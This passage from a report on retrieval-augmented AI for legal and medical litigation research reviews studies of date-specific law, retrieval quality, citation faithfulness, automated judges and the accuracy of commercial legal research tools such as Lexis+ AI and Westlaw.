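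A later court may overrule a decision on one point and leave the rest standing. A single withdrawal date for the whole judgment would either discard points that are still good law or keep the one that was overruled. Each point therefore needs its own date, and a person or a program has to read the later judgment to identify which points it changed.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested an easier version of this task in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* They gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that expressly overruled earlier cases, and asked which cases had been overruled. Across 236 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete and correct answer 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. A recurring mistake was to name only one of several overruled cases. The researchers left out decisions that only limited an earlier case, so partial overruling may well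 be harder. The models are also more than a year old.

### Finding the reference date

"Was ten hours too long?" might mean too long by the standards of 2018, which the system should answer from the 2014 guideline, or too long to prevent brain damage, which it should answer from the 2023 study. The safest design would ask the user which is meant, or run two searches and keep the answers separate.

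Existing systems solve a simpler problem. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) describes a system that identifies a date in the question and searches only the German statutes valid on that date. This works when the question describes one event on one day. But a medical case file may contain hundreds of dates, and the right one for causation is the close of argument, which may still be in the future when someone asks the question.

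Language models are poor at identifying which period's law applies to a case. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on samples from 51,956 Chinese civil judgments issued after the country's Civil Code replaced a set of older statutes in 2021. The models received the facts and the claim, without the court's reasoning, and had to name the provisions that applied. All nine scored above 70% when the new code governed and below 25% when the older law did. In 69% to 94% of their errors, the models applied the new code to a case governed by the older law.

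The models mostly knew the old law. When shown a provision, they correctly identified the statute it came from at least 88% of the time. A short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the law was retroactive raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14% to about 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 10% to 13%. A reminder is easy to add and worth including, but it does not replace having a person set the reference date.

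### Knowledge from after the event

Even if the filter works perfectly, the model may have learned about the 2021 revision in training. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that when retrieved text conflicts with what a model learned in training, the model can err by sticking to what it learned or by relying too much on a flawed passage.

Cymbler and colleagues' results suggest that models generally follow the retrieved text when the answer is a figure they can copy. They asked eleven models 209 questions about French tax rules on particular dates. The models averaged 3.0% correct from memory, 2.7% with the current text and 98.3% with a search that took account of dates. The first two scores are low largely because the researchers had removed every question that any model could answer from memory, and the current text lacked the answer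 to all but one of the remaining questions. The high score is more informative, although most questions named the relevant article, which made the search easier.

Prior and colleagues set harder problems, in which the models had to apply an old rule to a short scenario. On 113 questions about a single amended provision, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome 35% of the time from memory, 64% with web search and about 80% with either version of the date-filtered search. But its reasoning was fully correct only about half the time even with the filter, and many questions had yes-or-no answers that a model could guess. Web search also did noticeably worse on events before late 2014 than on later ones.

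The effect of using a source from the wrong date depends on what changed. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) found in *NitiBench+* that 50.7% of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite law that has since changed. When they gave 13 open-weight models the current text of amended sections instead of the text in force at the time, scores fell by an average of 0.25 points out of ten. They fell by 0.45 points where the rule itself had changed, and not at all where only the wording had. So a source from the wrong date will often do no harm, but a lawyer can't tell when without comparing the versions.

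In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions based on real changes between versions of clinical guidelines. GPT-5 correctly answered 80% of questions about the current version and 38% of questions about an earlier one. Search tools raised its accuracy on earlier versions to 52% at best. In one failure that the researchers examined, the system had found the right guideline, but a web search had also returned documents that conflicted with it. They did not test a search limited to guidelines in force in the relevant year, which would be the most useful test for courts considering such a system on the question of negligence.

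## From search to cited answer: where errors enter

A RAG system can give a bad answer even when its corpus contains only permitted documents and a date filter has removed those from the wrong period. The search may miss the passage that matters, or the model may misuse the passages it receives. The table lists the stages a question passes through, with a typical error at each.

| Stage | Input | Operation | Output | Typical error |
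|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Documents | Split them into passages and index them | A searchable index | A rule and its exception end up in different passages |
| Search | The question | Score the passages in the index against it | A list of candidates | The key passage is not on the list |
| Reranking (optional) | The question and the candidates | Score each candidate again, more carefully | The best few, in order | The key passage falls below the cut-off |
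| Writing | The question and the best passages | Predict the answer piece by piece | A draft | A statement contradicts the passages or comes from training |
| Citing | The draft and the passages | Attach a source to each statement | A cited answer | The source does not support the statement |

Many systems write the text and the citations in one pass, so the last two stages often happen together.

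### Keyword search, embeddings and reranking

Keyword matching scores each passage by the words it shares with the question. Rare words count for more than common ones, so a match on "haemorrhage" adds more to the score than a match on "patient". The method works well for exact strings, such as a drug name or "Article 92-2", but poorly when the passage and the question use different words for the same thing. A search for "sudden severe headache" may miss a guideline that uses only the term "thunderclap headache".

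Matching by meaning compares embeddings, the vectors described earlier, so it can connect the two phrases. But a passage can be close in topic without answering the question. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a search on whether poison ivy is contagious. The search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and one model used them in its answer.

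Some systems run both kinds of search and merge the results. Some also add a reranker, a model that processes the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. An embedding model has to summarise each passage before anyone has asked a question, whereas a reranker can check for the specific thing the user wants, such as a time limit. Rerankers are too slow to run on millions of passages, so they are run only on the results of the first search and cannot recover a passage it missed.

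Precision and recall measure how well the search worked. Both look at the top k passages, where k is usually the number that the system gives to the model:

precision at k = relevant passages in the top k ÷ k

recall at k = relevant passages in the top k ÷ all relevant passages in the corpus

Suppose a corpus contains four passages relevant to the delayed head scan, and three of them are in the top five search results. Precision is 60% and recall is 75%. If the system takes the top ten instead and the fourth passage is among them, recall rises to 100% but precision falls to 40%, and the six irrelevant passages may mislead the model. In litigation, low recall is probably more dangerous than low precision, because if the court discloses what the search returned, both sides can see the irrelevant passages but not the relevant ones it missed.

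### What 18 medical experts found

Kim and colleagues evaluated a typical medical RAG system stage by stage. Nine medical students judged the passages and citations, and nine residents or clinical fellows judged the answers. Together they made 80,482 judgments on 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval.

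The judgments relied on must-have statements, single facts that an adequate answer has to include. The 200 questions had 1,924 of these statements, drawn from experts' answers. A passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one. The researchers could not measure ordinary recall because nobody can count every relevant passage in a corpus of more than 50 million articles and passages. They instead measured coverage, the share of must-have statements that the retrieved passages supported.

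Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages returned by the search were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. Together, the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the must-have statements. Coverage was 53.6% for patients' questions but 27.8% for exam-style questions, which describe a case and often require some clinical reasoning to work out what to look up.

The models then made poor use of what the search had found. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages and Llama 27.4%. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages they cited were relevant, and those citations covered 30.6% of the must-have statements for GPT-4o and 22.1% for Llama. These figures do not measure misgrounding, because a passage counted as irrelevant could still support the minor point for which the model cited it.

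Of GPT-4o's references, 11.1% matched no retrieved passage, compared with 34.5% of Llama's. The researchers looked up a subset of these unmatched references and could not confirm the existence of 13.3% of those from GPT-4o and 77.2% of those from Llama.

Retrieval made the answers slightly worse overall. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual error fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. Both models also left out more. Answers covered must-have statements better than without retrieval when the search found support for them and the model cited it. But when the search found no support, Llama's coverage fell from 46.7% without retrieval to 39.4% with it. Llama had dropped facts that it included when it had no documents, and a lawyer who checks only the cited passages would not notice the omission.

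The researchers then tried two fixes together. They had the model draft an answer and used the draft as the search query, since a draft names diagnoses and findings that a relevant passage is likely to discuss. They also trained a small model on the experts' judgments to filter out irrelevant passages. The table shows the share of correct answers on 1,278 clinical cases from the JAMA journals.

| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG | RAG with both fixes |
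|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.5% | 64.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 71.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 80.4% | 84.4% |

On a separate set of 2,374 exam-style questions, the fixes improved on ordinary RAG for all nine models tested. But the gain over no retrieval generally shrank as the models got stronger, and it disappeared for the best two, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers suggest that strong models already contain much of the information in textbooks and journals, so retrieved passages add little and can still mislead.

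In the JAMA cases that experts checked, 36.3% of the cited passages were still irrelevant. A wrong draft can also misdirect the search. In one child's case, the draft favoured a parvovirus infection, and the search retrieved no evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis.

Retrieval is still useful in litigation. The study's questions mostly covered established medicine, whereas a patient's own records will not be in a model's training data. In the French tax test by Cymbler and colleagues, where the models could answer almost nothing from memory, retrieval helped a great deal. A court also needs a source that both sides can read, even when the model would have been right without one. The study's findings are also limited because it tested systems that search once per question, unlike the newer agentic products, and both models in the detailed part are old. The experts agreed only moderately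 on which statements were factual.

### How a model misuses a passage

A model may ignore a passage that contradicts its training. Earlier experiments disagreed about how often this happens. In one, models kept to their training about 47% of the time, while in another they followed the passage about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes much of the gap to the quality of the passages. A passage made false by swapping one name for another no longer quite fits together, and models are less likely to accept it than a fluent false passage.

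Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and similar works, and put a sentence with a wrong answer before each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already given their own answer earlier in the conversation, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. They fell further for well-known facts. A lawyer who asks a question first and supplies a guideline afterwards may therefore get an answer that follows the guideline less closely than if they had supplied it at the start.

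The high rates may not carry over to medicine. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), passages influence a model least on facts that change over time or that people dispute, and clinical recommendations often both change and are disputed.

A model can also mix what a passage says with what it learned in training. In an example from Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study. The study had used that dose to see how the body processes the drug and did not address which dose was safe. This is misgrounding, and it is hard to spot because a reader who opens the study will find "400 mg" in it.

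Misgrounding is possible because a model generally produces citations like the rest of its text, by predicting what comes next. A few matching words may be enough to make it cite a passage. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had a model answer questions from five passages. They then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the change it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the article was still available.

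The untrained baseline model's citations moved to the altered passage in 9% to 15% of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan describe the Wikipedia result as about one unfaithful citation in seven. But the test measures how easily a citation moves when someone plants matching words, so it doesn't show that one citation in seven is wrong in normal use. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters.

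Readers may not catch these errors. *FACTUM* (2026) cites research in which the number of citations influenced users even when the sources did not support the claims.

### The faithfulness score and citation measures

Ishihara and colleagues propose testing whether an answer keeps to its sources with the faithfulness score from Ragas, a software library for evaluating RAG. The software splits the answer into separate claims, checks whether each one follows from the retrieved text, and computes:

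faithfulness score = claims that the retrieved text supports ÷ all claims in the answer

Suppose that a system writes ten claims about the delayed head scan, and that the retrieved passages support eight of them. One of the eight is false because a review article misprinted a figure and the system copied it. Of the two unsupported claims, one is true. It states that this kind of bleeding often comes from a burst aneurysm, which the model learned in training. The other is an invented rule about the hospital's own scanning times. (The answer and its sources are made up.)

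| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the retrieved text | 7 | 1 |
| Not supported | 1 | 1 |

Accuracy and faithfulness are both 80%, but only seven of the ten claims pass both tests. If the operator replaced the faulty review with a correct one, only accuracy would rise, to 90%. Adding a textbook chapter on aneurysms instead would raise only faithfulness, also to 90%.

The faithfulness score is also limited because it counts support from anywhere in the retrieved text, not just from the passage the answer cites. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) instead measures citation precision, the share of citations that support their sentence, and citation recall, the share of sentences that have a supporting citation. Partial support counts as half.

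In the ten-claim answer, seven of the eight supported claims cite the right passage, and the other cites the wrong one. The claim about aneurysms cites a passage that does not mention them, and the invented hospital rule has no citation. Seven of the nine citations are good, so citation precision is 78%. If each claim is one sentence, citation recall is 70%, because seven of the ten sentences have a good citation. Someone preparing an expert report would need to fix both bad citations, but of these two, the faithfulness score reflects only the one on aneurysms.

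None of these measures detects omissions or checks whether the search retrieved the right sources. *Automated Call for Action* (2026), which describes a RAG system for environmental law, points out that a report can count as faithful even if it cites a wrongly retrieved source. For example, an answer about treatment in 2018 could score 100% while relying entirely on a guideline from 2021.

### Checking claims and tracing where they came from

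Ishihara and colleagues want a system to check each claim against the passages and trace its source. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested both ideas on six open models with up to about 15 billion parameters.

In one experiment, researchers took answers containing a figure, such as a year, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false figure throughout the passages and asked the question again. If a model repeated the original figure instead of giving the false one, it had drawn on its training rather than the passages. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from training, depending on the model. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those claims still had a citation, although no passage now contained the figure.

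These rates depend on the method. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when the false year was within five years of the true one and 16.3% when it was more than a century away. Crude edits such as replacing a single figure also make models less likely to follow a passage, so the rates could be lower with more natural text.

Automated checkers could not identify the claims that came from the model's training. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the model picking a citation that agrees with what it wrote. That explanation fits ordinary use, where the passage and the training often agree, but in this experiment the passages contradicted the claims, so a good checker should have rejected them. The four checkers tested, all small models trained to decide whether one text follows from another, evidently missed changed numbers, which is a serious weakness in work that involves many doses and dates.

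The best tracing method compared the model's predictions for the disputed figure with and without the passages. It scored 0.79 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At least 55% of its warnings were false alarms because few claims come from the model's training. The method also needs word probabilities that closed commercial models do not provide.

This is another reason for a court to ask only whether a permitted passage supports each claim. If the origin of one figure did matter, an expert with access to the system might be able to test it by changing the figure in the passage and asking again, as the researchers did. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest model in the study produced a more useful answer, which included the figure from the passage, the figure the model had learned and a warning that the source looked wrong.

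### Training models to follow evidence

Another remedy is to change the model itself. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to a question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score rewarded correct answers, valid formatting and, with double weight, reasoning that followed from the evidence. A separate, fixed model compared the reasoning with each piece of evidence and estimated whether the evidence supported or contradicted it.

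The medical test was to rank diagnoses in 1,000 intensive-care cases involving heart disease. The legal test used 173 multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam. In the table, "correctness" is the percentage of right answers in the legal test and a score out of 100 for the top three diagnoses in the medical test. The last two columns give the share of correct answers that the evidence supported. Tamo and colleagues call this share "faithfulness", but it differs from the faithfulness score described above.

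| Test | Model | Correctness before | Correctness after | Supported before | Supported after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Llama-3.2-3B | 37.0 | 54.5 | 72.5% | 87.5% |
| Medical | Gemma-3-12B | 46.5 | 49.3 | 56.3% | 65.9% |
| Legal | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 32.8% | 67.6% |
| Legal | Gemma-3-12B | 60.7 | 60.7 | 36.6% | 62.0% |

Support improved in all four rows, but the legal test was too small to show a clear change in correctness. The gains in the supported share also looked smaller, at 1.0 to 15.5 percentage points, when Tamo and colleagues rescored the medical answers with a model that was not used in training.

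A bigger model may still be the better choice. Without this training, Llama-3.3-70B answered 82.1% of the legal questions correctly. It gave a correct and supported answer to 50.4% of all questions, compared with 41.0% for the trained Llama-3.1-8B.

The same study tested Self-RAG, in which the model decides when to search and criticises the evidence as it writes. Self-RAG raised the supported share on the medical cases for three of eight models and lowered it for the other five, so asking a model to check its own work is not a reliable substitute for training it.

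Researchers disagree about the effects of training that rewards only correct answers. Khan and Bhuyan found no improvement in the citations of three search agents trained this way, although their test could have missed a change smaller than about seven percentage points. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, the rate of fabricated claims was 31.8% after such training, compared with 16.5% for a version trained on example answers. But Tamo and colleagues found that rewarding correctness alone moderately improved support, and adding the evidence reward improved it much more. The studies used different models and measures, so the conflict is hard to resolve. All three are consistent with rewarding support directly if that is what the user needs.

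### Refusing to answer

If the search finds nothing useful, a system for litigation should generally tell the user. In Kim and colleagues' improved system, the model answered without passages when the filter removed them all. That may be sensible in a medical exam, but it would break Ishihara and colleagues' proposed rule against answering from training.

Models are poor at abstaining when they lack the evidence to answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong models often gave a false answer when the passages were insufficient. In its own tests, on small models, an instruction to abstain did not work when the passages were misleading. The same instruction can also affect models very differently. Khan and Bhuyan told every model to reply "I don't know" when the passages fell short, and refusal rates ranged from 15% to 52%.

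A system that refused whenever its search found nothing relevant would also leave many questions unanswered, 31% of them in the 18-expert study. But a lawyer can respond to a refusal by searching elsewhere, which is much easier than finding an error in a confident answer. Questions that the passages only partly cover are harder to handle, because the system has to answer the covered part and refuse the rest.

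### How reliable automated judges are

Checking thousands of claims by hand is expensive, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human judges on whether cited passages gave full, partial or no support to a sentence. On 6,742 judgments that the humans made from scratch, GPT-4o chose the same level of support as the humans 56% of the time. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of all cases, compared with 35% for the humans.

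However, the humans were not clearly right. Another person who reassessed 537 cases agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original human judge. Agreement between GPT-4o and the humans also rose to 72% when the humans could see GPT-4o's verdict first, perhaps partly because it influenced them.

Newer automated judges do better in some tests. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1's faithfulness scores for 50 answers had a correlation above 0.77 with those of two human experts, whose scores had a correlation of 0.96 with each other. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), which tested answers about public health, the judge agreed with humans on faithfulness about as well as the humans agreed with each other, but it hardly agreed with them on factual consistency. A judge that works well for one property may therefore not work for another.

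Even a fairly low error rate adds up over a long answer. *Averaging Bias* (2026) estimates that the best judge it tested got 10% to 14% of sentences wrong, while the worst got up to 29% wrong. If errors are independent, a judge that is wrong 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of correctly assessing every claim in a ten-claim answer.

The choice of judge can also determine which product looks better. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored one of two models 0.10 higher than the other, but the difference disappeared when Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers. Ragas also gave all 20 hand-checked answers less than a perfect score, including five in which the human found nothing wrong.

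People also find these judgments difficult. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), two humans and two models rated 100 answers about biomedical claims, and at least three of the four agreed on the rating for evidence support in only 45% of cases. There is less evidence from law. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared models with a legal expert on 30 documents from the European Court of Human Rights, but the task was to judge whether extracts explained the outcome, which differs from checking a citation. Agreement was mostly fair at best, and the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. Automated judges are useful for finding claims that a person should check, but they are not reliable enough to certify an answer for court.

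### Inconsistent testing

Published scores are hard to compare because researchers test different things. Zhao, Miao and colleagues, in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 studies of RAG in health care from searches up to May 2026. Only 47 tested the search separately from the final answer. Of the 157, 41 checked whether the retrieved evidence supported the output, some by judging whole answers and others by judging single claims or citations. An answer with one unsupported claim in ten might fail when judged as a whole but score 90% when judged claim by claim.

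Only 26 of the 94 studies with human evaluators reported how well the evaluators agreed, and only 15 of the 41 that used a language model as judge reported any measure to control its biases. Zhao and colleagues also found that 140 of the 157 studies tested their systems only offline, outside any clinical workflow. Just nine examined how a system handles contradictory evidence, which is common in contested medical cases.

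## How accurate legal research tools are

Independent tests of commercial legal research tools are rare, partly because the makers restrict access. LexisNexis's terms of service forbid automated queries, for example, so a team from Stanford and Yale pasted its questions into the chat windows by hand. Their study, *Hallucination-Free?*, published in a journal in 2025, is the best-known test of these tools. But the answers date from March to May 2024, so the error rates describe old versions of the products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) also urges caution about applying them to current versions.

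### The Stanford study

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions about American law and registered them publicly before testing, so that they could not pick questions to suit the results. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice papers. Seventy were about law that differs between courts or had recently changed, and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 rested on a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

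An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. It counted as accurate if it was correct and cited valid authority, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citations. The grading was strict about authority, so a faithful summary of a case from the wrong jurisdiction was still a hallucination. It was more lenient about omissions, and a partly correct answer could count as correct. Another grader independently labelled 48 of the answers, and the two sets of labels matched 85% of the time.

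| Product (2024 version) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points on the 17% figures and six or seven on the 33% figure. GPT-4, tested without retrieval, hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools. But when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered directly, they were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI left so many questions unanswered because it searched only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for mistakes.

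Many of the errors involved real cases. When asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that a different judge had decided. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the US Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. It also described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

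The products list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could make an informed guess about what caused the hallucinations. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the search results looked relevant, so better search alone would probably not have fixed that product.

### The providers' objections

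Thomson Reuters first objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. The original version of the study, released in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. In Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), the company said Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for research into cases and statutes. Stanford replied that Thomson Reuters had refused several requests for access to AI-Assisted Research. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the study quoted an executive's claim that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero" without acknowledging that he was talking about the untested product. These were fair criticisms of the first version. Thomson Reuters then provided access to AI-Assisted Research, the product it had recommended, which hallucinated about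 twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

Thomson Reuters also objected, through Westlaw's head of product management, Mike Dahn, that the study included types of question its customers rarely or never ask. In the company's own tests, on hundreds of real research questions, the tool was about 90% accurate. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements.

Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compares this figure with Stanford's 42%, but the two may not measure the same thing. Stanford's figure excludes correct answers without citations, and Dahn did not explain how his graders treated those. Magesh and colleagues were testing whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, as some marketing claimed. They did not claim to estimate the error rate in everyday use, which they point out would require data that only the companies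 have. The oddest questions do not explain Stanford's lower figure, because accuracy was highest on questions with a false premise. Even if the company's figure is right, about one answer in ten was inaccurate.

LexisNexis objected that its own data suggested a much lower rate, and that it had released an improved version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, just after the researchers finished testing. The researchers accept that their results do not cover the new version. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* also defended the company's slogan, explaining that it had promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, not perfect answers. This defence is weak because, as the researchers note, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would keep that promise.

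Some of the dispute was about the word "hallucination". In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) proposed the word "errors" instead, because people often take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication. "Errors" would be clearer for lawyers, who might otherwise think that a tool that invents no cases makes no serious errors.

### The Vals reports

Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, has since run two larger comparisons with human lawyers. The first, in February 2025, covered seven tasks, including summarising documents and writing chronologies, but Vals left general legal research for later. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) lists the tools as CoCounsel, Vincent AI, Harvey Assistant and Oliver. LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from the parts Vals published. Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025* (2025) reports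 that AI beat the lawyers on four of the seven tasks. Those tasks mostly test how well a tool handles documents the user supplies, so they are closer to summarising a medical file than to finding the law.

The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), came out that October and covered legal research. Law firms, including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss, wrote 200 questions typical of private practice and supplied model answers. Vals later dropped one question because of an error. In July 2025, Vals put the questions to ChatGPT and three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). For comparison, lawyers at one US firm answered the same questions within two weeks and could use any research tools except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

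The overall score gave 50% of the weight to accuracy, 40% to the quality of the cited authority and 10% to presentation.

| | Overall score | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Three specialist AI products and ChatGPT | 74% to 78% | 78% to 81% |
| Lawyers without AI | 69% | 71% |

The lawyers' accuracy score comes from a press release by Alexi, which made one of the tested products.

These percentages measure points earned, not the share of answers that were right. Graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, and an answer with a minor legal error could still earn two. A tool could score 80% by answering four-fifths of the questions perfectly and scoring zero on the rest, or by making a minor error in 60% of its answers and none in the others. In litigation the second tool might be worse, because its mistakes would be spread over more answers and harder to notice. The scores also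 cannot be compared with Stanford's to measure how much the technology improved between 2024 and 2025, because the questions, products and grading all differed.

The comparison with lawyers is informative but somewhat unfair to them, because they tended to write short answers and lost marks for leaving out points in the reference answer. On whether the Federal Trade Commission regulates nonprofit organisations, the lawyers scored 18% and every AI product scored at least 80%, largely because the lawyers did not explain the exceptions. The lawyers had fewer zero scores than the AI products. On a question about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed broker, the lawyers recognised that it was about securities and scored 100%, while some of the AI products treated it as a question about real estate.

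Scores were on average 14 points lower on questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not fall and there were only 14 such questions. One asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The model answer, correct as of March 2025, named three states, including Colorado, whose scheme was due to end on 1 July, just as Vals began collecting answers. Even a carefully written test can therefore have the reference date problem that courts face. None of the specialist products mentioned Colorado. ChatGPT correctly identified the two states whose laws were still in force, but cited an article and no legislation.

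When ChatGPT could not find a particular judgment or law, it sometimes reported this and then answered from its training. Graders gave some of these answers partial credit, and they are useful to a lawyer starting research, but a court might forbid them. Under the proposal by Ishihara and colleagues, such an answer would be improper even if it were true, because no permitted source supports it.

### Current products

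The Vals research report did not include the market leaders, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out. At least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results published, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Vals allows vendors to withhold their results because it tests products only with their consent. The published scores probably make the industry's tools look better than they are, since a company with a poor result has more reason to withdraw. Vals also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

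The test also came too early to cover the newest designs. As far as Vals knew, none of the specialist products it tested had yet added agentic deep research. Thomson Reuters now offers it in CoCounsel Legal and has built its own benchmark, CoCoBench. Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, describes how experienced attorneys reviewed the product's work on 50 complex tasks. Longer tasks resemble lawyers' work more closely than single questions do. But Alexander works for Thomson Reuters, and a company that chooses the tasks for its own product can favour it without meaning to. Magesh and colleagues note that vendor-run audits of facial recognition and hiring software missed serious accuracy problems.

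In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. LLRX infers from the opinion that the lawyer used the tool after August 2025, so the case is some evidence that newer tools still make mistakes, or at least that lawyers still file briefs containing them. One brief cannot establish an error rate for today's products, and neither can the 2024 and 2025 tests.

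### Law students with AI tools

People using a tool may catch its mistakes or add new ones, so their error rate can differ from the tool's. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which upper-level law students completed six legal tasks. For each task, a student used Vincent AI (a RAG product), OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or no AI. A reasoning model works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. In this trial, o1-preview did not search a legal database.

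Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved the overall quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity, which accounts for both quality and time, on five of the six tasks. The significant gains ranged from about 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and from 34% to 140% with o1-preview. o1-preview deepened the students' analysis more than Vincent AI did, but it also introduced some hallucinations. Students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students with no AI.

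This is encouraging for retrieval, because clients and courts receive the users' finished work. However, the participants were students doing set tasks, and both tools are now old. Practising lawyers might check more carefully because they know the field, or less carefully because they are busy. The Vals reports do not test this, since their lawyers worked without AI.

### Does retrieval solve the problem?

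Zhang makes a much stronger claim for retrieval in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a July 2026 article in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*. Zhang argues that a model loses the link between a legal rule and its source in training, and that RAG restores it by instructing the model to use only the supplied excerpts and to say when they do not contain the answer. Zhang concludes that "reliability is baked into the architecture" and writes that CoCounsel "avoids the possibility of hallucinations".

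The article cites no test of a legal product to support this claim, and the evidence is against it. Even a model that has the right excerpts and keeps to them can misread them. In the Stanford study, Westlaw's tool wrongly stated that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*. The passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

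Zhang acknowledges weaknesses, including failed searches, arguments split between passages and models' tendency to overlook evidence in the middle of a long input, and so wants a person to verify the output. This advice is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the architecture ensures reliability.

The Vals research test and the student trial together suggest a narrower conclusion, that retrieval from a good legal database helps most with finding real and relevant authority. In the Vals test, the specialist products were no more accurate on average than ChatGPT, but they scored six points higher for the authority they cited. ChatGPT also searched the web, so the test compared kinds of source rather than tools with and without retrieval. Citing real and relevant authority makes an answer much easier to check, which is an advantage in litigation.

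### Checking a document with 30 citations

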